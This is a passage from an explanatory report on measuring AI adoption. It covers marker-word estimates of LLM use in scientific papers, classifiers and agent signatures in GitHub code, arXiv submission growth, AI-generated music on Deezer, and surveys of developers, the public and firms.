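Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, used the same method on 1.1 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024, but counted all words instead of only adjectives. An LLM asked to write a paper from its title would invent results, so they had one summarize a human-written paragraph as an outline and then write a new paragraph from the outline. The AI examples therefore had nearly the same content as the human ones.

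| Papers | November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science (arXiv) | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science (arXiv) | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio journals | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics (arXiv) | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

The rise began about five months after ChatGPT's release, which is plausible given how long a paper takes to write. The November 2022 figures are again false alarms, so AI probably accounted for about 20 points of the computer science figure and about 5 points of the mathematics one. Validation errors were under 3.5 points, which is small compared with the rise in computer science but large compared with the rise in mathematics.

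Abstracts by first authors who had posted three or more preprints in the previous year had a slightly higher estimate (22.9%) than those by less prolific authors (20.0%). The difference was similar between short papers and long ones. When Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers from February 2024, only two disclosed using an LLM for writing, so counting disclosures would have missed almost all LLM use.

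The main weakness is the AI examples, since nobody knows which models and prompts scientists use. In the single-word example, $f-h$ is 0.5 points. If AI puts the word in 6% of sentences, the estimate is 10%, but if a different prompt lowers that to 3.5%, the estimate doubles to 20%. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports a similar gap in practice. Two teams used mixture models on computer science abstracts posted to arXiv in early 2024 and got 35% and 18%.

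### Nine in ten papers by the end of 2025

Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the PubMed study, wanted more than a lower bound but did not want to generate AI examples. Their solution starts from the same equation, $\alpha = (f-h)/(a-h)$, applied to whole papers. They can observe $f$ and project $h$, but not $a$, the share of AI-assisted papers that contain a marker word. Since $a$ can't exceed 1,

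$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{f-h}{1-h} \;\ge\; f-h$$

The last term is the old frequency gap, and the middle one is a tighter bound. In the example of 1,000 abstracts, 900 would have had no marker word without LLMs, and 135 of those (15%) gained one. If LLM use was equally common among the other 100, 15% of all the abstracts went through an LLM.

If a set has enough marker words, nearly every AI-assisted paper will contain at least one, so $a$ is close to 1 and the lower bound becomes an estimate. But if the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper will contain one too, and the estimate becomes unstable. The team started from the 379 style words found in the PubMed study and tried sets that included progressively more common words. They discarded sets with a standard error above 2.5 points, then chose the one with the highest estimate.

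The data were the full texts of 1,194,287 papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a public archive of open-access biomedical papers. The analysis included only English papers with an introduction, methods, results and discussion, and projected each word set's share using data from 2018 to 2022.

| Part of the paper | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
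| Discussion | 14% | 43% | 68% | 78% |
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Introduction | 11% | 34% | 50% | 63% |
| Results | 11% | 30% | 47% | 58% |
| Methods | 11% | 29% | 46% | 54% |

By the end of 2025, an estimated 89% of papers showed signs of LLM-assisted writing somewhere in the text. Long sections give authors more chances to use an LLM, so the team also compared random passages of 255 words, about the length of an abstract. In December 2025 the estimate was 68% for passages from discussions, 32% for those from methods sections and 40% for those from anywhere in the paper. The 89% figure is compatible with most passages having no detectable AI use.

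#### How far to trust the 89%

Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 simulated texts with 500 marker words, each of which LLMs used 1.5 to 6 times as often as humans. For every true share from 0 to 100%, the method's estimate was within 2 percentage points, while the old gap was much too low. This shows that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. But the simulation supplied the human word frequencies, which researchers must project three years ahead for real papers. It also left out authors who delete marker words. Unlike Liang and colleagues, the team did not test the method on real papers with a known share of AI text.

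The projection matters because the estimate depends on a small minority of papers. For comparisons between countries, the team used a fixed set of 251 words. About 95% of 2025 papers contained at least one of them, and the resulting estimate of 68% implies a projected share of about 84%. This means 16 papers in 100 were projected to have no marker word but only 5 did, so LLMs seem to have affected 11 of the 16. The estimate then applies that proportion to the other 84 papers, where nobody can observe LLM use directly.

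Those 16 papers come disproportionately from countries where most people are not native English speakers. In 2022, 21% of papers from those countries had no marker word, compared with 8% from English-speaking countries. LLM use is also higher in the non-English-speaking countries, at an estimated 72% in 2025 against 37%. Weighted by the number of papers, these two figures average about 61%, not 68%. Part of the difference could come from a changing mix of countries, because the paper counts cover 2017 to 2025. Still, the method probably overstates the share for the whole archive by several points, and the 89% may be too high for the same reason.

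Other evidence supports a high figure. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a separate estimate by Siler, based on full papers from four publishers, that rises from 12% in 2023 to 36% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. They consider this estimate too low because it assumes that human and AI writers never use marker words at the same rate. Surveys of researchers also report heavy use of LLMs. A cautious reading is that well over half of biomedical papers in late 2025 involved an LLM, and perhaps nearly all did.

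### Why 13.5% and 89% are not points on one curve

Most of the apparent growth in LLM use from 13.5% for 2024 to 89% for the end of 2025 disappears if we change one thing at a time.

| Estimate | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| 13.5%, PubMed abstracts, 2024 | |
| 31%, PubMed Central abstracts, 2024 | The estimation method and the collection of papers |
| 52%, full papers, 2024 | The amount of text in which a marker word can appear |
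| 77%, full papers, 2025 | One year |
| 89%, full papers, December 2025 | The last month instead of the year's average |

The first two changes account for about 38 points of the difference, and growth over time accounts for the other 37. The first reported share is also a lower bound, while Holzwarth and colleagues present the second as an estimate of the actual share, so the two can't be compared even for the same papers.

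The rows for full papers form a series because they share the same method, archive and amount of text. They rise from 19% to 52% to 77%, while the abstracts rise from 9% to 31% to 53%. Both series grow rapidly and show no sign of leveling off in 2025, though growth for full papers has to slow as they approach 100%. Both lag actual use, since a paper published in December 2025 may have been written months earlier.

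### Authors delete known markers

In March and April 2024, Liang and his co-authors published lists of words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "meticulous", "pivotal" and "realm". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked such words in 1.29 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. The listed words and "delve" began to decline in April 2024. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept rising, and "is" and "are", which it tends to underuse, kept falling.

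Geng and Trotta conclude that authors had learned which words looked suspicious and removed them while continuing to use LLMs. OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a less likely explanation, because the decline began in April and a new model would take some time to affect finished papers. The paper that identified "significant" as a marker had also received far fewer citations than the two with the lists, so fewer authors would have known to avoid the word.

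Authors can reduce AI-associated words by changing the prompt instead of editing by hand. When Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became less common but did not disappear.

A chart of "delve" alone would therefore suggest that scientists began to give up on LLMs in spring 2024, when broader measures show use growing quickly. Avoidance makes the marker-word estimates too low. The same happens if people who never use LLMs start to avoid "delve" for fear of looking as if they do, because human writing then contains fewer markers than the projection assumes. Large sets that include ordinary words are less affected. One of the 379 markers is "these", which few authors would think to delete. It appeared in 50% of PubMed Central abstracts in December 2025, compared with a projected 33%.

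Researchers have also begun to look at sentence patterns. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies the rise of antithesis (setting one idea against another) in papers on natural language processing. But authors can remove these patterns too once they are well known.

### New models prefer other words

Marker words also go out of date when the models change. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, took 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had LLMs that four companies released between late 2022 and December 2025 rewrite them and write titles for them. The newer models have largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Several often put "via" and "beyond" in titles, and in real arXiv titles both words rose clearly above their earlier trend only from 2025. "Furthermore" rose sharply in abstracts and then fell back almost to its earlier trend. Most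 of the models overuse it, but GPT-5 nano does not, so the fall may mean that authors have moved to models like it.

When several models are in use, their preferences can cancel out. Geng and colleagues model the ratio of a word's actual frequency to its projected frequency as an average over human text and each model's text. For two models, with invented numbers, suppose that humans write 40% of abstracts, a model that doubles the word's frequency processes 20%, and a model that halves it processes 40%. The ratio is

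$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.0$$

The word's frequency has not changed, although LLMs processed 60% of the abstracts. Other words would show different ratios, so researchers can solve for the shares by using many words at once. But they again have to guess which models and prompts people use.

In the same experiment, newer models' rewrites tended to share more words with the original abstracts than older models' rewrites did. If that also holds for the way scientists use them, the same amount of use will produce a smaller signal each year.

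Outdated marker words are a smaller problem for the PubMed Central estimates up to 2025 than one might expect. Holzwarth and colleagues found that almost all of the 379 words, which came from 2024 data, were still more common in 2025 abstracts than in 2022 abstracts. Anyone who extends the series will have to repeat that check, because a falling estimate could mean either that AI use had declined or that the words no longer indicated it.

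### People pick up the words

Avoidance and new models make AI use look lower than it is. Imitation has the opposite effect, because a scientist who reads many LLM-edited papers may start to write "underscore" without using an LLM, and the methods would count the scientist's own papers as AI-assisted.

Speech is useful for detecting imitation of LLMs, because people can't run a conversation through a chatbot first. Kobak et al. and Holzwarth et al. both cite a study by Yakura et al. that found evidence of LLMs influencing the way people speak. Geng and Trotta cite another study that followed the influence of LLMs on academics "from writing to speaking". Some of this influence may not be imitation, since a speaker can read from a script or slides that an LLM wrote.

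Both PubMed teams think that imitation is smaller and slower than direct use, but neither measured it. Marker words tend to appear together, which supports their view, because a person imitating LLM wording would probably pick up a few words at a time, whereas an LLM can put a dozen into one paper. Among 2024 PubMed Central papers that used any of the terms one study examined, nearly half also used "underscore", compared with 3% to 14% in 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT?* (2025). The correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" rose from 0.03 to 0.45.

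Imitation should also grow with time, so it could bias the 2025 estimates more than the 2024 ones. The country figures imply that 84% of 2025 papers would have contained a marker word without LLMs. If imitation had raised that to 90%, LLMs would account for the marker words in only 5 of the other 10 papers in every 100, and the estimate would fall from 68% to 50%. That would be a lot of imitation for three years, but nobody has shown how much there was.

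### Polishing and drafting

The excess-word methods count a paper the same way whether an LLM fixed the grammar of one paragraph or wrote the whole text, since either can leave "notably" in it. The mixture method gives less weight to light edits. When Liang and colleagues had an LLM proofread papers from before ChatGPT, the estimated AI share rose by only about 1 point. When they had one expand outlines of peer reviews into full text, the method counted almost all of the result as AI-written. Its estimates for 2024 are lower than the 52% for full papers partly for this reason and partly because it counts sentences rather than papers.

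Even a light edit can raise or lower the number of marker words. Wu and colleagues show several rewrites of a sentence that begins with "Additionally", one of the ten common markers in the PubMed study. The rewrite requested to polish the language kept the word. The one requested for better fluency replaced it with "Moreover", which is not one of the ten, and the one requested to make the text more convincing to reviewers replaced it with "Notably", another of the ten. A count of the ten words would fall only after the second edit.

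Detection software measures something closer to drafting. Richard She of Nanyang Technological University ran the detector Pangram on thousands of biomedical papers, and it classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of those from 2025 (*How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?*, 2026). Marker words imply that LLMs affected the text of 77% of papers from the same year. Both figures could be right if most authors use LLMs for editing. But detectors can also miss AI text. When Geng and Trotta tested another detector, Binoculars, abstracts fully revised by GPT-4o mini scored almost the same as the originals.

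Other features of papers also suggest that much AI use is editing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.5 million full texts from five disciplines from 2015 to 2025. The frequency of some words shifted, but most trends from before 2023 in structure, content and collaboration continued with few detectable breaks. One apparent exception, a fall in the diversity of biomedical topics, was largely due to article formats becoming more standardized. If LLMs were writing most papers from scratch, one would expect larger breaks, though a skilled author can have an LLM draft a paper that follows the usual conventions.

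The share of AI-assisted papers also differs from the share of scientists who use AI. A paper shows marker words if any of its authors used an LLM on the text. If five authors each edited a paper and each had an independent 35% chance of using an LLM, 88% of such papers would involve an LLM. In practice one or two people often do most of the writing, which would bring the two shares closer. Prolific authors also count once for every paper, and in computer science they use LLMs somewhat more. As arXiv submissions grow, prolific authors may gain weight in the average, which would raise the share of AI-assisted papers even if no scientist changed their habits.

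## Public code and the volume of new work

Researchers look for AI use in the code that programmers publish on GitHub, as they do in the papers that scientists post on arXiv. Each GitHub project keeps its files in a repository, and developers change them through commits, which are bundles of related changes with a date, an author and a short message. Researchers can train a classifier to tell AI-written code from human code, much as they use marker words in papers, or search for the signatures of coding agents, which are AI systems that can edit files, run tests and commit the result with little human input. GitHub also supplies plain counts, such as the number of commits, which AI can raise even when nobody can tell which commits it wrote.

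### Recognizing AI-written functions

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for Python functions, the self-contained blocks that make up most programs.

1. They collected functions that people had certainly written. Most dated from 2018, before capable AI coding tools, and some came from 2022 and 2024, because programming styles change.
2. They had one LLM describe each function in English and a second LLM write a new function from the description. With a single LLM doing both jobs, the copy would have resembled the original too closely.
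3. They trained a neural network to tell the human functions from the AI ones.
4. They ran it on 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024. The data covered all US developers they could identify, plus a sample of 2,000 developers per quarter in each of five other countries.

The classifier had an AUC of 0.964 on functions it had not seen in training. Given one random AI-written function and one random human-written function, it gives the AI-written one the higher score 96.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

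Even a good classifier flags some human code by mistake, which matters most when AI code is rare. Suppose it flags 90% of AI functions and 5% of human ones. With no AI code at all, it flags 5% of functions. With a true share of 30%, it flags 30.5%. Researchers can calculate the true share with the same equation as for a single marker word, but both rates can change over time. If human style changes so that the classifier flags 10% of human functions, a flagged share of 30.5% means a true share of about 26%. Daniotti and colleagues put the US share at about zero in 2020, so false alarms do not seem to inflate the early estimates. The later estimates are harder to check, because few functions from 2024 are certain to have been written without AI.

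| Country | Estimated share of Python functions written by AI, December 2024 |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The US share rose abruptly after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The *Science* version by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) uses a smaller dataset of 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and puts the US share at 29%, compared with 30.1% in the earlier version. The difference reflects the new dataset and does not mean that use fell. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, a press release from several coauthors' research institute, gives 5% for 2022 and 29% for early 2025.

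Part of the gap between countries may come from how AI use is measured. Many Chinese programmers use a rival site, Gitee, and those who post on GitHub may differ from the rest. If the classifier recognizes some models' code better than others', differences in which models people use would also look like differences in how much they use AI.

In the 2025 version, AI wrote 41% of new GitHub users' functions and 28% of the most experienced users' functions. The average could therefore rise just because more newcomers joined. It also measures the share of functions written by AI, not the share of developers who use it.

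To estimate the effect on output, the team compared each developer's commits in quarters when they used more AI with their commits in quarters when they used less. The 2025 version found 2.4% more commits at the average US level of use, and the published version found 3.6%. Developers may use AI more in busy quarters, and the team acknowledges that its design is not ideal for showing cause. In a placebo test, code falsely flagged as AI-written in the years before AI tools did not predict output. In the published version, only experienced developers gained significantly, although newcomers use AI more, so a researcher who inferred AI use from rising output would miss many of the heaviest users.

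### Signatures that coding agents leave

These estimates stop in early 2025, just as coding agents were arriving. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace:

- commits from an account that belongs to the agent
- a line in the commit message, such as one naming Anthropic's agent Claude Code as co-author
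- the agent's name next to the developer's in the author field
- a file of instructions for the agent among the project's files

No single kind of trace captures all AI-assisted coding. In data up to October 2025, searching by account found 28,154 Claude Code commits, or 3.3% of the 850,157 found by also searching commit messages. OpenAI's agent Codex appears in pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into a project, but rarely in commits. Counting only pull requests, however, would miss 79% of the projects where commits show the use of Claude Code.

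Khosravani and Mockus counted more than 320,000 signed agent commits a month by April 2026, up from 75,000 in December 2024. This total is probably far too low. It includes only 4% more Claude Code commits in April 2026 than in October 2025, yet Horikawa, Li and colleagues (*Agent or Human?*, 2026) found 141,034 Claude Code commits in just 1,226 repositories between June 2025 and August 2026.

Developers can also replace Claude Code's signature with any text, and they can turn off the signature in Cursor, another coding tool. Horikawa and colleagues report that three consecutive releases of Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, changed the default setting for naming Copilot as a co-author. Each of these changes could raise or lower the count of Copilot commits even if people worked the same way.

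Other traces suggest how much the signatures miss. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found traces of agents in 71.8% of 12,794 projects created after August 2025 and in 26.5% of 127,670 older projects. An earlier estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) was 15% to 19% of projects in October 2025. But Robbes and colleagues could not attribute any commit to an agent in 27% of the new projects with agent files. Some developers of these projects may have set up an agent and never used it, and others may have hidden its commits.

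The 71.8% applies only to new projects with at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, drawn with a sampling tool that covers only projects starred by at least ten users. A project a few months old reaches those thresholds more easily with an agent's help, so the sample overrepresents projects that use one. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and people who make such tools are unusually likely to use agents themselves.

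### Recovering the unsigned commits

A classifier might recover the commits that signatures miss. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by hiding the signatures and training detectors on what remained. The best detector on the full test set had an AUC of 0.859. But at the true proportions, only 33.2% of the commits it flagged carried a signature.

The figure is low because signed commits are rare, making up 5.9% of the test set. Out of 10,000 commits, 590 would have a signature. The detector would find about 290 of them and also flag about 590 unsigned commits. Some of these unsigned commits may be agent commits whose signatures the developer switched off, but nobody can check which.

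Most of the signal came from the commit message rather than the code. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. The best AUC from the code changes alone was 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size and message length, the AUC of the better of their two main detectors fell from 0.86 to 0.60 for Claude Code. A user who asked for short messages would be very hard to detect.

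The detectors also became less reliable over time. A Copilot detector's score fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of Copilot's commits followed its standard message template. A vocabulary-based detector trained only on other agents scored 0.524 on Claude Code, barely better than guessing.

These results don't refute the findings of Daniotti and colleagues, because their classifier judged single Python functions, whereas real commits mix languages and often mix human and AI work. But the team made the test functions behind its 0.964 score in the same way as the training functions. The classifier probably scores lower on code that developers have edited or that newer models wrote, so extending the series past early 2025 would require new training examples.

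Signatures appear in about 6% of commits in the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, far below the 29% of US Python functions that a classifier attributed to AI. The two methods measure different things, because a classifier can detect code that a developer pasted from ChatGPT or accepted from an autocomplete tool, which usually has no signature. The repositories were also at least five years old, and older projects use agents less.

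### From lines of code to apps that people use

Counting new work doesn't require determining who wrote what. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools they used. It studied autocomplete tools, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. The table shows average activity after developers adopted all three, as a multiple of activity without them.

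| Count | What it measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | The amount of text written or changed | 17.3 |
| Files touched | How widely the changes spread | 3.9 |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | Proposals to merge finished work | 2.5 |
| Projects | Repositories in which the developer was active | 1.5 |
| Releases | Numbered versions packaged for users | 1.3 |

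The 2.8 for commits is the 180% increase that MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, reported alongside the 30% for releases.

The comparison group is similarly active developers from the same week one year earlier. Current non-adopters would have been a poor choice because many may use AI privately. But as in the comparison of two winters on Stack Overflow, anything else that changed during the year can affect the result. People may also adopt an agent because they are about to start a large project, and would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These steps reduce the problem, but matching on past activity can't account for developers' plans.

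They explain the shrinking multiples by human bottlenecks. An agent can write code quickly, but people still have to review it and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, $A$, with human effort, $H$. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for illustration, the output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

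The exponent corresponds to the estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If $H$ stays at 1, output rises by 24% when $A$ rises from 1 to 2.8, and by only 26% when $A$ grows without limit.

New apps show the same weakening. Demirer and colleagues tracked new products in four marketplaces from the date each first appeared. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly on Google Play, but has changed little on SourceForge, a site for open-source software. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.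 They also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where AI could have increased use.

The multiples apply only to developers who adopted the tools, so the number of adopters remains unknown. If developers were otherwise equally active, an 18% rise in total commits could come from 10% of them using all three kinds of tool and each making 180% more commits, or from 45% using only autocomplete, which Demirer and colleagues estimate raises commits by 40%.

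Taken together, the two studies leave the gain per user uncertain. Daniotti and colleagues' 3.6% is an average over everyone, including people who never use AI. If every user gained 40%, that average would mean only 9% of US developers were using AI in early 2025, which is hard to believe when AI was writing 29% of functions. Errors in classifying code probably make the 3.6% too small, and the timing of adoption may make the 40% too large.

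### More papers after the cap

Paper counts are ambiguous in the same way, because a rising total can mean more authors or more papers per author. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of new limits, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and by 40% a year over the last two. If the slower growth had continued, September 2026 would have had about 24,700 submissions. The actual total was about 15,700 higher, and this excess was 39% of that month's submissions.

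AI is the most likely cause of most of that excess, but the excess does not measure the number of AI-assisted papers. If an author uses an LLM to polish a paper that would have appeared anyway, that paper does not add to the excess, and evidence from marker words suggests that this is common.

Growth varies by field, though reports disagree about how. Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, says that computer science submissions grew sixfold in two years. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, reports the same growth for arXiv's artificial intelligence category, which is one part of computer science. Avasthi's version is more plausible. If all of computer science had grown sixfold while other fields did not shrink, it could have supplied at most 19% of submissions in 2024, which seems too low for arXiv's largest field.

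Part of the growth comes from people who submit many papers. Boboris describes a sharp increase in submissions per author. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a "relatively small proportion of authors" was sending in many low-quality papers. From 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with at most three under consideration at a time.

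Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to tell whether the cap slowed growth. The cap may have had little effect because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to take turns submitting.

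The cap does make the count more informative about people. At two papers each, October's 42,152 submissions required at least 21,076 submitters, whereas before October the same total could have come from far fewer. A few very prolific authors therefore can't account for the whole October total, though some submitters may have been acting on a colleague's behalf. The minimum also includes submitters who used no AI.

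### Tracks that almost nobody plays

Music is a more extreme case. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks. Yet they account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters can upload tracks and use software to play them to collect royalties. If 85% of those streams are still fraudulent, real listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

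AI tracks get a low share of streams partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer says its detector recognizes music from the most widely used generators, such as Suno and Udio, and that it can add others once it has examples. Tracks from a new generator could therefore go undetected for a while, so the 90,000 figure may be too low. Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as large.

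How many people upload the AI tracks is unknown, and the volume puts almost no limit on it. Suppose that uploaders of AI music make up a share $p$ of all uploaders and that each uploads $m$ times as many tracks as the others do. If $V$ is the AI share of all tracks, then

$$p = \frac{V}{V + m(1-V)}$$

When half of all tracks are AI-generated, $p$ is 50% if everyone uploads the same number of tracks. It falls to 9% if AI uploaders are ten times as productive, and to 1% if they are a hundred times as productive. A person can generate a track in very little time, and someone who hopes to profit from fraud has a reason to upload thousands.

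Coding agent activity can vary widely between projects. Khosravani and Mockus counted distinct versions of the Claude instruction files in each project that had them. The median project had 3 versions, but one project in a hundred had more than 211, and the largest had 5,820. Because a few projects account for much of the total, they treat the number of projects as the better measure of adoption.

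A small volume of new work can also reach many people. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, according to Deezer's internal data, while 74% of the streaming users surveyed thought they had none. If both figures describe the same population, at least 31% of people have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. These listeners are part of the audience for AI music, but they may never have generated a track themselves.

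## How the signals compare with direct measures of use

In four of the seven cases, most of the people behind the statistic are programmers, so the nearest direct measure is a survey of programmers. Stack Overflow added questions about AI tools to its annual Developer Survey in 2023. The share of respondents who used these tools rose from 44% that year to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). In the 2026 survey, 83% used at least one AI tool at work, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

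The 2026 figure is not comparable with the earlier ones. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that until 2025 the survey asked about AI tools in a respondent's "development process". In 2026 it asked about the respondent's role at work and offered a list of tools to tick. Both changes probably raised the figure, because work includes more than development and a list reminds people of tools they might have forgotten, so the real rise since 2025 may be less than 4 points.

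Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own site, blog and email list, and people choose whether to answer. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found a higher share in its 2026 survey, with 96% of working developers using AI at work, according to DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026), a news item that its site labels as AI-generated. Each survey had about 30,000 respondents, so chance would produce a gap of less than a point. The 13-point gap must come from who answered or what the surveys asked.

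Headlines from these surveys can also mislead. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, but the breakdown behind that figure covers only people who use AI daily. Only 74 of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust in AI ticked "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". If 17% of respondents use no AI at work, most of them must have skipped the question or never saw it.

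### Surveys of the public and of firms

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of American adults under 65 who use generative AI rose every quarter, from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports the same survey, puts the share at 60.8% in August 2026. The one-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each wave surveys about 5,000 people.

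The drop among workers is harder to dismiss. Bick and colleagues found that the share using AI for their jobs fell from 45% in May to 40.5% in August. With about 3,500 workers per wave, chance should rarely move the figure by more than about 2.5 points. The drop may be temporary, since August is a holiday month and the team does not adjust for the season. The next wave will give a better indication.

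Other polls disagree more seriously. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65% of American adults used an LLM in the week before their May 2026 poll, but *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 49% had ever used a chatbot. Weekly users cannot outnumber people who have ever used the technology, so the polls must have reached different people or measured different things. For example, some people may count the AI answers in a search engine as using an LLM but not as using a chatbot.

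How often people use AI can change a great deal while the number of users barely changes. The share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. Over roughly the same months, the share using it at all rose by only about 3 points in the series by Bick and colleagues. Paid use is rarer still, at 2% to 3% of households in the card data Illingworth cites from two banks.

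Surveys of firms differ the most. Between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 19.8% for the end of that period and 37% for firms with at least 250 employees. But in a November 2025 survey of executives, 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

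Firm size, the main cause that Allen names, accounts for only 14 of the gap's 60 points. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey answers by employment, which raises its figure from 18% to 32%. The rest of the gap must come from who answers and how they understand the question. An executive may count any use by anyone, while about a tenth of the people who answer for firms in the Census survey don't know whether their firm uses AI.

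Spending records don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but they cover fewer firms. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* finds that 46.6% of businesses use AI. Ramp issues payment cards to companies and sees only its own customers' purchases, so its data miss free tools and firms that use other providers.

AI companies' own counts are the largest. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, up 71% from 700 million in July 2025, 14 months earlier. The share of American adults using any generative AI rose by only about 12% in relative terms between August 2025 and August 2026, so much of ChatGPT's growth probably came from other countries or from occasional users who became weekly ones. A worldwide count doesn't show how many members of a particular forum or contest use AI, so it is useful mainly for showing when use grew.

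### What people use chatbots for

Survey breakdowns by type of use matter because each platform can record only some types. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) summarizes a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. Finding information was the most common use (35.1% of adults), followed by generating ideas (22.9%), work (20.9%) and school (11.7%). Only 4.5% had used AI instead of hiring a person.

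According to Ardan Labs, the 2026 Stack Overflow survey found that 69.3% of developers use AI to generate code in areas they know, 63.8% to debug or restructure code, and 59.4% to answer straightforward technical questions. The first two uses should leave traces on GitHub, and the third should reduce the number of questions on Stack Overflow.

The uses rank differently in chat logs. Chin and colleagues report that writing made up about a quarter of conversations in the OpenAI and Upwork sample, followed by customer service and technical support (6.5%) and art and illustration (5.9%). In the survey by Bick and colleagues, the job tasks for which workers most often use AI are reading documents for technical information (61.3% of the people who do that task), preparing research reports (60.7%) and analyzing data for trends (57.5%).

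Logs measure the share of conversations, while the survey measures the share of people, so a few people who chat constantly about one subject can dominate a log. Logs also usually lack the user's occupation, and the team's working paper finds that researchers tend to sort too many chats into generic activities. For example, a chat about a legal brief might count as "writing". The task in a chat may not match the user's job either. OpenAI found that 43.5% of the work messages it could assign to an occupation's tasks belonged to an occupation other than the user's.

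### Each signal against its nearest measure

The best causal studies and the best surveys cover different years. The Stack Overflow and freelance estimates end in 2023, but the population survey by Bick and colleagues started in August 2024. The direct evidence for the first year after ChatGPT's release is mostly OpenAI's counts and one round of the Developer Survey. Only the signals from scientific writing and public code extend into the period with many surveys.

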